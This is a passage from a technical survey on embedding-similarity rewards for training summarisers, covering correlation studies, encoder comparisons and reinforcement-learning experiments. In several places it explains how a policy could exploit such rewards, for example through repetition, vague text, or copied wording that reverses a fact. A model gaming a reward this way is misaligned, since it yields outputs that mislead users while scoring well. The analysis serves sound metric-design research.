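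The two cosine scores have precisions of 0.42 and 0.44, which is not much better than guessing. Ties aside, at most two of the five summaries can be good, so picking two at random would give a precision of at most 0.40. If each score marks two summaries per article, the ratio of precision to recall implies about 1.8 good summaries per article, and random picks would have a precision of about 0.36.

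The reference summary has a cosine of 1 with itself, so if Böhm and colleagues scored it like the other four summaries, it took one of the top two places for every article, however the raters judged it. This could raise or lower the figures, depending on how good the references are.

Böhm and colleagues also distinguish a good metric, which should rank summaries of every quality level, from a good reward, which mainly needs to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. The fixed scores did poorly by this standard for rewards. Summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 as lower-rated ones, and the two cosine scores showed a similar pattern. A policy that already writes decent summaries would therefore get little guidance from these scores on how to write excellent ones.

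### Different datasets give different winners

Bhandari and colleagues measured how much of the reference's content each summary covered, which is narrower than overall quality. They broke each reference into short facts, about ten on average, and asked four crowd workers which facts a reader could infer from each summary. One reference about a football match contains 13 facts, including that Bayern Munich beat Porto and that the score was 6–1. The workers found seven of the 13 in a summary by the system BART. This human score uses the reference as the standard for what is important, and it would not change if a summary stated every fact twice.

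Of the eight scores they tested, Sentence Mover's Similarity is the closest to a single cosine between whole texts, though none of the eight is exactly that. It matches the sentence embeddings of two texts so that the total distance is as small as possible. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, the ROUGE scores did best at the summary level, ahead of every embedding-based score. On two older datasets, from the TAC evaluation campaigns of 2008 and 2009, the best scores were MoverScore, which matches word embeddings, and a score that compares how often word pairs occur.

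The same score on the same dataset can correlate strongly with human ratings at one level of analysis and hardly at all at the other. On the eleven extractive systems, MoverScore had a correlation of 0.74 at the summary level and 0.05 at the system level. These systems were probably so similar on average that small errors determined their ranking.

The strangest results are for TAC-2009, where BERTScore, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and a word-embedding score all had negative summary-level Pearson correlations with human judgement. These results do not directly contradict the earlier studies that Böhm and colleagues cite for ROUGE's reliability, because those studies compared systems. Bhandari and colleagues do report one negative system-level correlation, for ROUGE-2 among the best TAC-2009 systems. But a negative summary-level correlation for ROUGE-1 would mean that people preferred summaries sharing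 fewer words with the references, and all four scores did moderately well on the other datasets. A peculiarity in the 2009 data is a more likely explanation than BERTScore ranking summaries backwards.

### Which qualities the scores track

An overall correlation can hide that a score tracks one quality and misses another. *OpinSummEval* (Shen and Wan, 2023) looks at four qualities separately. Fourteen systems summarised Yelp reviews of 100 businesses, with eight reviews per business, and two annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5. Aspect relevance, the closest of the four to coverage, is whether the summary reflects the aspects that the reviews mainly discuss. Self-coherence means that the summary does not contradict itself, and sentiment consistency means that its opinions match the reviewers'. The table gives summary-level Kendall correlations between the human ratings and three similarity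 scores, and between the human ratings and ChatGPT's grades.

| Score | Aspect relevance | Self-coherence | Sentiment consistency | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Sentence Mover's Similarity | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.11 means Sentence Mover's Similarity orders about 56 per cent of pairs of summaries as the annotators do, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. ChatGPT matches the annotators on 65 per cent of pairs for the same quality.

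All three similarity scores are close to useless for judging sentiment. In one example, the reference warns readers off a restaurant's gyros, while the machine summary begins "I love pita cafe" and calls the gyro meat fresh. The summary's ROUGE scores are still above average for the system that produced it, because both texts are about gyros, service and food. Embedding scores can have the same problem if the encoder places texts on the same subject close together regardless of the opinions they express.

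BERTScore did best on readability in that study, but Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, found that it did best on factual accuracy for the news summaries of *SummEval*. Its Kendall correlation was 0.53 with factual accuracy, 0.29 with fluency, 0.27 with coverage and 0.07 with coherence. On summaries of Reddit posts, its correlation was slightly higher with coverage (0.35) than with accuracy (0.29). Its correlation with coverage was 0.15 on scientific papers and −0.46 on government reports, so the results hardly support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that embedding-based scores excel at checking coverage.

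*Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues, 2025) reports separate human scores for coverage and redundancy. The task is to reduce a large collection of arguments on a debate topic to a short list of main points. Four annotators counted how many reference points each of 126 summaries covered and how many distinct points it made. They agreed fairly well, with average correlations between annotators of 0.70 for coverage and 0.72 for redundancy.

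Altemeyer and colleagues tested the best-match formula from the Topic-F1 reward, using reference points in place of document topics. With BERTScore similarities, recall correlated with human-judged coverage at 0.40 within a topic and 0.25 across topics. Precision had a correlation close to zero, as expected of a measure that does not penalise omissions, so combining it with recall lowered the within-topic correlation to 0.24.

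A version closer to the rewards discussed here uses a Sentence-BERT model that Altemeyer and colleagues had trained further on matching arguments to points. It counts a reference point as covered when its similarity to some summary point exceeds a threshold. Within topics, its correlation with human ratings was 0.55 at a threshold of 0.80 but −0.02 at a threshold of 0.50. So a sentence encoder can track coverage reasonably well, given training data for the task and human ratings for choosing the threshold. GPT-4o-mini, which counted the covered points as the annotators did, reached a correlation of 0.80.

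They tested only GPT-4o-mini against the redundancy ratings, where it reached 0.82, and did not test any similarity score. Few studies compare an embedding-based score with human ratings of redundancy. Chen and colleagues did so for news summaries and reported the 0.41 mentioned earlier, but the score they tested includes an explicit penalty for repetition. *SummEval* has no separate redundancy ratings because its raters counted repetition as part of relevance.

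*Sentence Embeddings as an intermediate target in end-to-end summarisation* (2025) reports a case in which plain cosine similarity ranked the system Bottom-Up above USEsum, although Bottom-Up's output was repetitive. Cosine similarity also overrated a baseline that averages the document's vectors. Both results would be expected from the formula for a whole-text cosine. The measure was still useful for comparing two systems of similar design, and in the end-to-end evaluation it was the only automatic score to rank USEsum highest.

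### When the reference is the problem

A score that compares a summary with a reference can be no better than the reference. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, tested this by gradually replacing references with three random sentences from the source document. The more references they replaced, the less ROUGE-1 agreed with human ratings of relevance at the system level. They did not run this test on embeddings, but cosine similarity to three random sentences would have the same problem. Real datasets also contain bad references. Gigant and colleagues cite a count by Maynez and colleagues, who found that 76.9 per cent of the human-written summaries in XSum, a popular news dataset, had at least one word that the article did not support.

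Even good references can now limit how useful a similarity reward is. For *References Matter* (2025), three computational linguistics students rated summaries of 48 documents without knowing which were written by humans and which by language models. The models' summaries typically scored higher. If a reward measures similarity to the reference, a policy that already writes better summaries than the reference loses reward for any improvement that makes its summaries less similar to the reference.

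Shen and Wan suspect that the references also explain why scores that don't use them generally did better in *OpinSummEval*. SUPERT, for example, reached 0.54 for aspect relevance at the system level but only 0.17 at the summary level.

Removing the reference does not solve the problem, though. Gigant and colleagues found a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.91 between BERTScore and human ratings of relevance on government reports. The figure of −0.46 from Nguyen and colleagues comes from the same collection of human ratings of 12 systems. The most obvious difference is that Gigant and colleagues compared summaries with references, while Nguyen and colleagues set out to evaluate without them and so presumably compared each summary with the full report. A standard BERT model reads at most 512 tokens, and a government report is many times longer. If the program cut the report off at that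 point, summaries would score well for resembling its opening pages. Whatever the cause, a developer who switched from a reference-based to a source-based reward on these documents might get the opposite ranking of systems.

### Summaries by current language models

Most of the evidence so far concerns older systems. The *SummEval* summaries used by Nguyen and colleagues come from systems of 2017 to 2019, and only one of the six systems behind their new patent dataset, GPT-3.5, is a chat model, though they present their work as a study of language-model summaries. *UniSumEval* (2024) is more up to date, covers several kinds of document, and compares ROUGE and BERTScore with a language-model grader on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. The similarity scores agreed with people about as well as the grader did in a few areas, such as reports and medical literature, but in general they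 agreed much less on all three qualities.

*LIDS* (2026) reports a much more favourable result, a Pearson correlation of 0.904 between a new similarity measure and human ratings. The test used 30 summaries of a single article, each with an average rating from 48 people. The summaries were deliberately varied from excellent to very poor, which makes a high correlation easy to achieve. If the spread in quality were a fifth as large and the measure's errors stayed the same size, the standard correction for a narrower range would give a correlation of 0.39. GRPO compares samples from a single policy, so their quality probably varies much less than it did in this test.

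Embedding similarity may agree with human ratings even less on specialised documents. *BenGER* (2026) tests answers to German legal problems rather than summaries, but its scores also compare a text with a reference. Over 45 answers, sentence-embedding similarity correlated at 0.32 with human grades, against about 0.70 for BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. The graders used a rubric based on the same reference solution, which favours all of these scores, including embedding similarity. In law, replacing a term with a near-synonym can make an answer wrong but may barely change its similarity score.

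### Summaries from a policy in training

All these correlations were computed on existing summaries. Training a model to maximise the similarity score can soon produce text unlike anything the raters saw. For example, if no system in a dataset submits an uncut copy of the article, the correlation is unaffected by the perfect cosine similarity such a copy would have with the source.

Some datasets include summaries from systems trained with reinforcement learning. Several of the 25 systems in Bhandari and colleagues' study had used ROUGE as a reward, and ROUGE still agreed best with human ratings of those news summaries. One system, SemSim, was trained with a semantic-similarity objective, but it produced only one in 25 of the summaries, too few to show how well a similarity score works on the output of a policy that has optimised it.

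In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) describes how developers have validated metrics against human ratings and then used them as rewards. He also discusses Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A correlation coefficient is of little use for predicting this problem because it does not distinguish random errors from consistent ones. Two scores might both have a summary-level correlation of 0.33, one because its errors are random and the other because it always overrates repetition. Over thousands of updates, the random errors would largely cancel out, as they do in a system average, and the policy could still improve, whereas the consistent error would keep pushing the policy towards repetition.

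## How much the choice of embedding model changes the reward

If the encoder places summaries with a certain fault too close to the comparison text, those summaries earn too much reward on every article. To measure how much the encoder matters, researchers swap it while keeping the summaries, formula and human scores the same.

### One cosine, several encoders

In *SUPERT*, Gao, Zhao and Eger (2020) ran such a swap on the news datasets TAC-2008 and TAC-2009. Each topic in the 2008 set has ten articles, four human-written references and 57 machine summaries of at most 100 words. Gao and colleagues computed a vector for every sentence, averaged the article vectors and the summary vectors separately, and took the cosine of the two averages. This score could serve as a source-based reward.

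The human scores were Pyramid scores. For these, annotators divide the references into short content units and weight each unit by the number of references that contain it, so a fact that all four writers included has a weight of 4. A machine summary's score is the total weight of the units it conveys, relative to the highest total a summary of comparable size could reach. Repeating a unit does not raise the score. Pyramid scores therefore measure how well a summary covers the content that the reference writers treated as important.

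The table gives the average summary-level Pearson correlations. RoBERTa and ALBERT are later variants of BERT with different pretraining.

| Comparison of summary and source articles | TAC-2008 | TAC-2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, BERT | 0.035 | 0.130 |
| Cosine, RoBERTa | 0.100 | 0.262 |
| Cosine, ALBERT | 0.152 | 0.247 |
| Cosine, Sentence-BERT | 0.304 | 0.371 |
| Cosine, word-count vectors | 0.364 | 0.388 |
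| Soft word alignment, RoBERTa | 0.366 | 0.357 |
| Soft word alignment, Sentence-BERT | 0.466 | 0.436 |

With plain BERT, the cosine has almost no relation to coverage on TAC-2008. With Sentence-BERT, it tracks coverage far more closely, even though the model's training data contained no summaries. The ranking of the weaker encoders changes between 2008 and 2009. ALBERT scores higher than RoBERTa in one year and lower in the other, while ELMo, an older network, scores just below ALBERT in 2008 (0.139) but well above it in 2009 (0.334).

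Word-count vectors still beat every embedding cosine. They have one entry per vocabulary word, give rare words more weight, and cannot detect paraphrases. This limitation probably mattered little here, since most systems of that period copied sentences from the articles.

### Aligning words and choosing what to compare with

The largest correlations in the table come from changing how the vectors are compared. Soft word alignment keeps a separate vector for each word piece. It gives each text a total weight of 1, spread over its words, and finds the way to move one text's weight onto the other with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving weight between two words increases with the distance between their vectors.

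Suppose a summary is "bridge closes", the comparison text is "crossing shuts Monday", and all words within a text have equal weight. Each summary word has a weight of 1/2, and each comparison word must receive 1/3. A weight of 1/3 can move from "bridge" to "crossing" and from "closes" to "shuts", but the remaining 1/6 from each must go to "Monday", which is similar to neither. Omitting the day therefore lowers the summary's score. The omission would be much harder to detect in an average of word vectors.

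On TAC-2008, alignment raised RoBERTa's correlation from 0.100 to 0.366. Switching to Sentence-BERT and keeping the plain cosine would have raised it less. A developer who compares encoders under only one formula may therefore change the encoder when changing the formula would help more.

Gao and colleagues then replaced the full articles with a pseudo-reference, a reference summary built from selected source sentences. With Sentence-BERT and soft alignment, the first ten sentences of each article gave a correlation of 0.492 on TAC-2008, while ten random sentences gave 0.163. They also used Sentence-BERT to find the important sentences, either by centrality or by grouping similar sentences and taking the middle of each group. These selections gave correlations from 0.383 to 0.461, below the 0.466 for the full articles. News articles put their main facts first, and position was a better guide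 to importance than similarity between sentences. For documents without that layout, Gao and colleagues suggest keeping all the sentences.

All of these scores are far below the 0.747 that ROUGE-1 achieved with the four human-written references. The comparison favours ROUGE, because the Pyramid units come from the same references. But it suggests that information about which content matters improves a metric more than a better encoder does.

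### A good encoder for one formula can be a poor one for another

Böhm and colleagues tried three encoders with SimRed, the reward that averages sentence similarities and subtracts a charge for redundancy. The first was a convolutional network (CNN), which slides filters over the word vectors and keeps each filter's strongest response. The second used power means, a family of averages with the formula

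Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where the x values are the entries of the word vectors in one dimension. For the values 1 and 3, p = 1 gives the ordinary mean, 2, and p = 2 gives about 2.24. As p goes to plus or minus infinity, the result becomes the maximum, 3, or the minimum, 1. Böhm and colleagues calculated all four and joined them into one long vector. The third encoder was BERT, from which they took the vector of the special marker at the start of the text.

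They also fed the same kinds of embeddings into a small network that takes the document and summary vectors side by side as input and outputs a score. In both cases, training pushed the score of the better-rated summary in each pair above the other's. The table gives the Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Encoder | SimRed | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.396 | 0.318 |
| Power means | 0.370 | 0.354 |
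| BERT | 0.325 | 0.505 |

The encoders rank in opposite orders in the two columns. BERT's vectors evidently contain information about quality that a trained network can extract, but the angles between them reflect that information poorly. The poor cosine results for plain BERT in *SUPERT* fit this explanation.

Swapping encoders in SimRed is a less controlled comparison than the swap on TAC-2008, because the CNN learned all its weights from the ratings, while BERT and the power means stayed fixed under a single trainable layer. The choice of loss also mattered. When Böhm and colleagues trained SimRed to predict the ratings themselves, power means scored 0.354, the CNN 0.340 and BERT 0.266. A lead of two or three hundredths is therefore a weak reason to prefer one encoder over another.

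Good results on one kind of summary also do not carry over to another. On TAC-2008, where each summary covers ten articles, Gao and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.022 for the learned BERT reward.

### Bi-encoders and cross-encoders

A cross-encoder can compare individual words across the two texts, so one would expect it to give a better reward than a bi-encoder. Beken Fikri and colleagues tested both designs with the same Turkish version of BERT and training data. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings.

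| Score | Relevance | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The cross-encoder and the bi-encoder both beat ROUGE and BERTScore, but the cross-encoder's advantage over the bi-encoder is small where it matters most. It leads by about 0.01 on relevance. On consistency it leads by 0.07, but the Spearman correlations are almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.33. Training data made more difference than the choice between the two designs. Without the natural language inference data, the bi-encoder's correlation with relevance was 0.55.

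The ratings cover 50 articles with one summary each, so they can't show whether either design correctly ranks several summaries of the same article. With only 50 summaries, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.75. The interval for the difference between two scores' correlations on the same summaries is narrower, but a lead of 0.01 is still not evidence that one score is better. Beken Fikri and colleagues report agreement among their five annotators of only 0.33 to 0.35.

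Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues got the opposite order when they chose a reward for their sentence-shortening model. They trained a version with each reward and compared its output with 280 correct compressions, using the F1 score for shared words. The bi-encoder reward gave 0.624, the cross-encoder 0.598 and an inference model 0.564. The inference model may have scored lowest because it estimates whether the original sentence entails the shortened one, and an entailed sentence can leave out almost everything important.

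The models in this comparison also differed in training data as well as design. The bi-encoder was a general-purpose model trained on a large, varied collection of text pairs, while the cross-encoder was trained on the Semantic Textual Similarity benchmark. The two studies also differ in language, comparison text and outcome, so together they give no general reason to prefer either design.

### Small edits that change the meaning

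A reward should fall when a summary names the wrong person or reverses a decision, but many encoders are trained on data in which such differences lower the similarity score only partly. In the similarity benchmark that Beken Fikri and colleagues translated, human raters gave "A man is playing a guitar" and "A girl is playing a guitar" a score of 2.8 out of 5. An encoder that reproduced this score exactly would give a summary that named the wrong guitarist more than half of the maximum score.

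Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, developed a way to test for such errors on a large scale. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph and generates a new sentence from it. It can negate a verb, swap two participants, delete a detail, or replace a word with its opposite or a more general term. For example, it can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". An encoder should place the original closer to a paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the altered sentence. Two people checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed that almost all had a different meaning from the original.

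In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) extended this test to more than 275 languages and to whole paragraphs. They compared a translation with the original English text and with an altered version, and counted how often the original scored higher. Guessing would be right half the time. No model got every case right, including recent ones such as Google's EmbeddingGemma. Negation was the easiest change to detect on all three datasets, while swapped roles, opposites and more general terms were harder. Larger models built from text generators did no better than smaller encoders.

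Length made the task harder still, even though the program altered only one sentence in each text. On one dataset, accuracy was 15.4 per cent lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, and on another it was 16.0 per cent lower. Averaging can explain this. Suppose a text has n sentences whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that an edit gives one sentence a cosine of 0.8 with its original. The cosine between the old and new texts is then

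1 − 0.2/n

which is 0.80 for a single sentence but 0.98 for ten. If a writer instead rewords all ten sentences harmlessly, and each keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its original, the cosine for the whole text is 0.80. One false sentence in ten would cost a policy far less reward than an accurate paraphrase of the whole reference.

A single word in a long sentence can have a similarly small effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. After "not" was inserted into a long sentence about the availability of grants, its cosine similarity to the original was 0.98. A version that differed by two words but kept the positive statement scored lower, at 0.96.

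*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that embeddings from both BERT-style encoders and models built from large language models preserve numerical details poorly. A summariser that changes £4 million to £40 million might therefore lose almost no reward.

Shames El Deen and Awad (2026), in *Extractive Summarization for Arabic Documents Using SAraBERT*, compare a few short sentences with a reference that means "The boy ate an apple". With the Arabic encoder AraBERT, "The child ate a cat" has a cosine of 0.873 with the reference, while "The child ate fruit" has only 0.867. A jumble of the reference's own words, with two of them repeated, scores 0.930. Shames El Deen and Awad conclude that embeddings do not capture redundancy or coverage. They add ROUGE and a comparison of word repetition to their score, and divide the cosine by √(distance + 1), where the distance is the straight-line distance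 between the vectors. That division alone puts the fruit sentence ahead, at 0.335 against 0.330 for the cat sentence. The examples are few and short, but they show that ungrammatical text can have a high cosine.

### Similar wording or similar meaning?

Tests of this kind can also make encoders look worse than they are. A reversal often changes one word, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. An encoder that responds to wording will then score the reversal higher, even if it also responds to meaning.

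In one task from *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025), models had to place paraphrases closer to a sentence than versions with a different meaning. None of the trained models beat randomly generated embeddings. The paper attributes this to surface similarity, which may have misled the models. Random embeddings are right half the time, so a model can do worse only if something in the sentences systematically misleads it.

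Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two effects. He studied software that accepts two texts as equivalent when their cosine similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, and measured word overlap as the number of words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. When people write examples naturally, reversals have an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full paraphrases about 0.06. Frias compared nine encoder configurations on two tasks using such examples, and in 13 of the 18 results, every reversal scored higher than every faithful paraphrase.

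He then built sets in which same-meaning and different-meaning pairs had equal overlap. The probability that a same-meaning pair scored higher now ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, where chance is 0.5. On close paraphrases and full reversals with an overlap of about 0.72, the two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90, while one configuration in actual use stayed near chance. Encoders can thus distinguish meaning to some degree, but some do it much better than others. However, each task had only ten pairs of each kind.

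The configuration near chance came from a working system that checks whether a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning. It accepted all 56 instructions whose meaning Frias had changed, with cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997. An instruction changed from withholding a study drug to administering it scored 0.96. Changes to quantities and from "must" to "should" were even harder to detect than negation, and usually scored higher than faithful rewrites.

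Both situations can arise when training a summariser. Samples from one policy often share most of their wording, so two of them may differ mainly in a name or a number. A good encoder then has some chance of ranking them correctly. But if one summary copies the reference's words and reverses a fact, while another reports everything correctly in different words, the encoder is likely to favour the false one.

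Choosing the encoder that scores best on a test set may not fix this. Frias tried one of the two best encoders in the same kind of check. Its average accuracy across changed and unchanged instructions was below chance on two sets, at 0.485 and 0.433. An inference cross-encoder had a 0.831 probability of telling the two kinds of instruction apart on the first set, but only 0.533 on separately written examples.

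### Why unrelated texts can score high

Some encoders give two unrelated texts a cosine of 0.8, so a score that high does not always indicate close agreement. Many encoders learn from pairs of matching and non-matching texts, and training only requires the matching pairs to score higher than the non-matching ones, which can still score well above zero. Texts in one collection also share a language, a genre and a format, which raises every cosine.

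Suppose each embedding is the sum of a common part of length 2, the same for all texts, and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two texts have a cosine of c, the full cosine is

(4 + c) / 5

Unrelated texts (c = 0) score 0.8, and identical texts score 1. This compression does not change any ranking, because the score rises steadily with c. A cosine of 0.84 corresponds to c = 0.2, and 0.86 to c = 0.3.

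The ranking can change if some texts are more generic than others. A vague summary whose individual part has length 0.5 and is unrelated to the reference has a cosine with the reference of 4 / (√4.25 × √5), or 0.868. It ranks above a specific summary with c = 0.3, which scores 0.860, because the vague summary is close to every text.

### Subtracting a baseline cosine

Pappone and colleagues subtracted each explanation's similarity to an average embedding from its score, because cosines between explanations were generally high. In the constructed example, the average embedding is roughly the common part, and its cosine is 0.970 with the vague summary and 0.894 with the specific one. After subtraction, the vague summary scores −0.102 and the specific one −0.034, so the specific summary now ranks higher. Pappone and colleagues report that the rescaled difference was never negative in their training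 and spread well between 0 and 1.

The subtraction has a side effect, which follows from the formula. If g is the unit vector of the reference, r that of the average and v that of the new text, the reward before rescaling is

v · g − v · r = v · (g − r)

This difference is largest when v points in the direction of g − r, away from the average, and not when v equals g. In the example, an exact copy of the reference gets 1 − 0.894, or 0.106. A text whose embedding has the same common part but an individual part 1.5 times as long has a cosine of 0.984 with the reference and 0.8 with the average, so it gets 0.184. A policy might be able to reach such a vector by filling a summary with terms specific to the article. Subtracting the common part from both embeddings before taking the cosine would also remove the compression, and would give an exact copy the highest score.

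### Thresholding and rescaling

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, handle the narrow range differently. They trained a model to translate from Tibetan and to write Tibetan headlines, using the cosine s between its output and a reference. The reward is zero when s is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise

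(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Zhang, Liu and colleagues set τ at the minimum adequate similarity that the model reached after brief supervised training, so that reinforcement learning would not amplify noise among poor outputs. With τ = 0.80, cosines of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 become rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This rescaling matters to GRPO only because they add a second reward, for staying in the right language, and the rescaling gives similarity more influence on the total. They need the language reward because their encoder is multilingual and may score a mixture of languages highly.

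The 0.80 threshold does affect GRPO. If the two weakest summaries had cosines of 0.76 and 0.78, both would get zero and training would no longer distinguish between them. If all four were below the threshold, similarity would contribute nothing to the update.

A fixed threshold also assumes that a given cosine means the same thing for every pair of texts. Frias found that the best cut-off for a single encoder differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between closely and loosely worded pairs. The same τ could give zero to an accurate summary worded differently from the reference and partial credit to a false one that copies the reference's wording. Rescaling of this kind also cannot rank "The child ate fruit" above "The child ate a cat", because it never reverses the order of two cosines.

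### Comparing encoders before training

Before training starts, a developer can check how much the reward depends on the encoder. The developer uses the starting policy to generate several summaries per article for, say, 100 articles, with the same sampling settings as in training. They then score all the summaries with several encoders and compare the rankings within each article. Average cosine similarities are not a useful comparison, because one encoder may give higher scores than another even when both rank the summaries the same way.

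Suppose two encoders give these scores to four summaries of an article:

| Summary | Encoder A | Advantage | Encoder B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −1.34 | 0.62 | −1.13 |
| 2 | 0.82 | −0.45 | 0.70 | +1.13 |
| 3 | 0.84 | +0.45 | 0.69 | +0.85 |
| 4 | 0.86 | +1.34 | 0.63 | −0.85 |

GRPO would make the fourth summary more probable with encoder A and less probable with encoder B. The encoders agree on three of the six pairs. When they disagree about a pair, one of them must be wrong, unless the two summaries are equally good. Their average error rate is therefore at least half the rate of disagreement, or 25 per cent here. Pairs on which the encoders disagree are the best ones to show to human raters, because each judgement counts for one encoder and against the other.

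Agreement between encoders is weaker evidence, because they can share a fault. All nine configurations in Frias's tests responded strongly to word overlap. The developer should therefore add altered copies of good summaries, each with one swapped name, changed number, reversed statement, repeated sentence or missing fact, and check that the score falls. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did a simpler check on a small set of sentence pairs, confirming that their encoder gave higher scores to pairs that were closer to equivalent. The developer's set should also include accurate summaries in different words, to test whether they score higher than the altered copies. Someone other than the person who chose the encoder should write some of the examples, because the repairs that worked on Frias's first set failed on texts from a separate source.

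## Training experiments that reward similarity to a reference summary

Tests on an encoder show which errors a reward fails to penalise, but not whether a policy will learn to make them. To find out, researchers have to train the same model with likelihood alone, with a ROUGE reward and with an embedding-similarity reward, then ask people to compare the outputs. Few experiments do all of this, and some of the relevant ones use translations or exam answers instead of summaries.

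### A similarity scorer in translation

In *Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation*, Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata (2019) trained a model to translate from German to English, rewarding it for similarity to a human translation. Their scorer is a BERT cross-encoder trained on the Semantic Textual Similarity benchmark to rate sentence pairs from 0 to 5. After ordinary likelihood training, they trained the model on the reward together with the likelihood loss, which had a weight of only 0.005. For comparison, they trained another copy with GLEU, which measures shared word sequences, as the reward. The table gives the results for one test set of image captions and one of TED talks. The order was the same on two further test sets.

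| Training | BLEU, captions | Similarity, captions | BLEU, talks | Similarity, talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 22.22 | 3.03 | 13.43 | 2.80 |
| GLEU reward | 25.83 | 3.15 | 14.59 | 2.89 |
| Similarity reward | 24.70 | 3.21 | 14.56 | 2.99 |

The similarity reward raised BLEU, which was not used in that training, and this is better evidence of improvement than the rise in the scorer's own rating. But the GLEU reward also raised the similarity rating, by two thirds as much as the similarity reward did on the captions and about half as much on the talks. Much of the gain may therefore have come from moving closer to the reference in any way. No one rated the translations, and Yasui and colleagues called the evidence for their method inconclusive because the model rarely paraphrased.

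Some outputs also failed to end properly, probably because the program removed the end-of-sentence marker before passing the text to BERT, so the policy received no reward for producing it.

*ニューラル機械翻訳のための強化学習における様々な評価指標報酬の調査* (二宮, 中谷 and 梶原, 2023), a later Japanese study of translation rewards, found a clearer difference. A BLEU reward improved only scores based on surface text matching, while some BERT-based rewards, including one trained on semantic similarity, improved several kinds of score. A translation has to convey everything in its source, so neither study tests whether a similarity reward teaches a model what to leave out.

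### BERTScore as the reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) tested BERTScore as a reward, which is similar to the sentence-embedding reward but compares embeddings of word pieces. The summariser, a small recurrent network that could copy words from the article, was trained on CNN/DailyMail and on Gigaword, a dataset of headlines for short pieces of news text. The table gives the CNN/DailyMail results, where a 5-gram is a sequence of five words.

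| Training | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repeated 5-grams | 5-grams not in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 62.77 | 29.46 | not reported | not reported |
| ROUGE-L and likelihood | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.82% | 21.32% |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-L | 65.01 | 33.61 | 50.41% | 34.70% |
| BERTScore and likelihood | 66.64 | 31.28 | 25.98% | 31.80% |
| BERTScore only | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.03% | 41.35% |

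The drop in repetition from 66.82 to 22.03 per cent is the most striking result on redundancy in this literature, but the BERTScore reward may have discouraged repetition or the ROUGE reward may have caused it. A repetition figure for the likelihood-only model would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not report one. The experiment also omitted the rule that Paulus and colleagues used to block repeated phrases when generating summaries, so the ROUGE policy's repetition went unchecked.

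On Gigaword, where the paper measured repetition of single words, the pattern was less consistent. The pure BERTScore policy repeated 7.20 per cent of its words, against 11.57 per cent for ROUGE with likelihood. BERTScore with likelihood repeated the most, at 20.15 per cent.

Best matching alone ignores repetition, as the bridge example showed, but BERTScore's word vectors depend on context, so a repeated word may match the reference less well. In one Gigaword example, the headline "eu finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro" scores 96.63. Ending it with "euro euro" lowers the score to 95.05. A version ending "to adopting euro" is faithful to the article but scores 90.38, so the reward penalises an accurate extra word about four times as heavily as the repeated one.

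Crowd workers then compared outputs for 500 items without seeing the reference. On CNN/DailyMail, they judged the pure BERTScore policy's summary more relevant in 48.7 per cent of cases and the ROUGE-and-likelihood policy's in 38.5 per cent, with the rest tied. If each item received one judgement, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. The BERTScore policy's lead was larger for fluency, at 54.0 to 31.7 per cent, perhaps because the judges were mainly reacting to the other policy's repetition.

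People therefore preferred the BERTScore policy even though its ROUGE-L was lower (30.96 against 33.07), which is a good reason not to choose between these two rewards by ROUGE. The judges never compared the BERTScore policy with the likelihood-only model it started from, so their votes show that BERTScore was a better reward than ROUGE in this set-up, but not whether reinforcement learning helped at all.

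For another headline, one policy wrote "verbrugghe takes victory in tour de romandie prologue stage", while the pure BERTScore policy wrote "wins victory", which is redundant. The change lowers BERTScore by 0.15 points and ROUGE-L by 11.69 points. If the self-critical method sampled the "wins" version and used the "takes" version as its baseline, the difference that drives the update would be 0.0015 with BERTScore and 0.117 with ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 1. BERTScore therefore barely discourages the redundant wording, for the same reason that it allows good paraphrases.

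### Whole-summary similarity in Turkish

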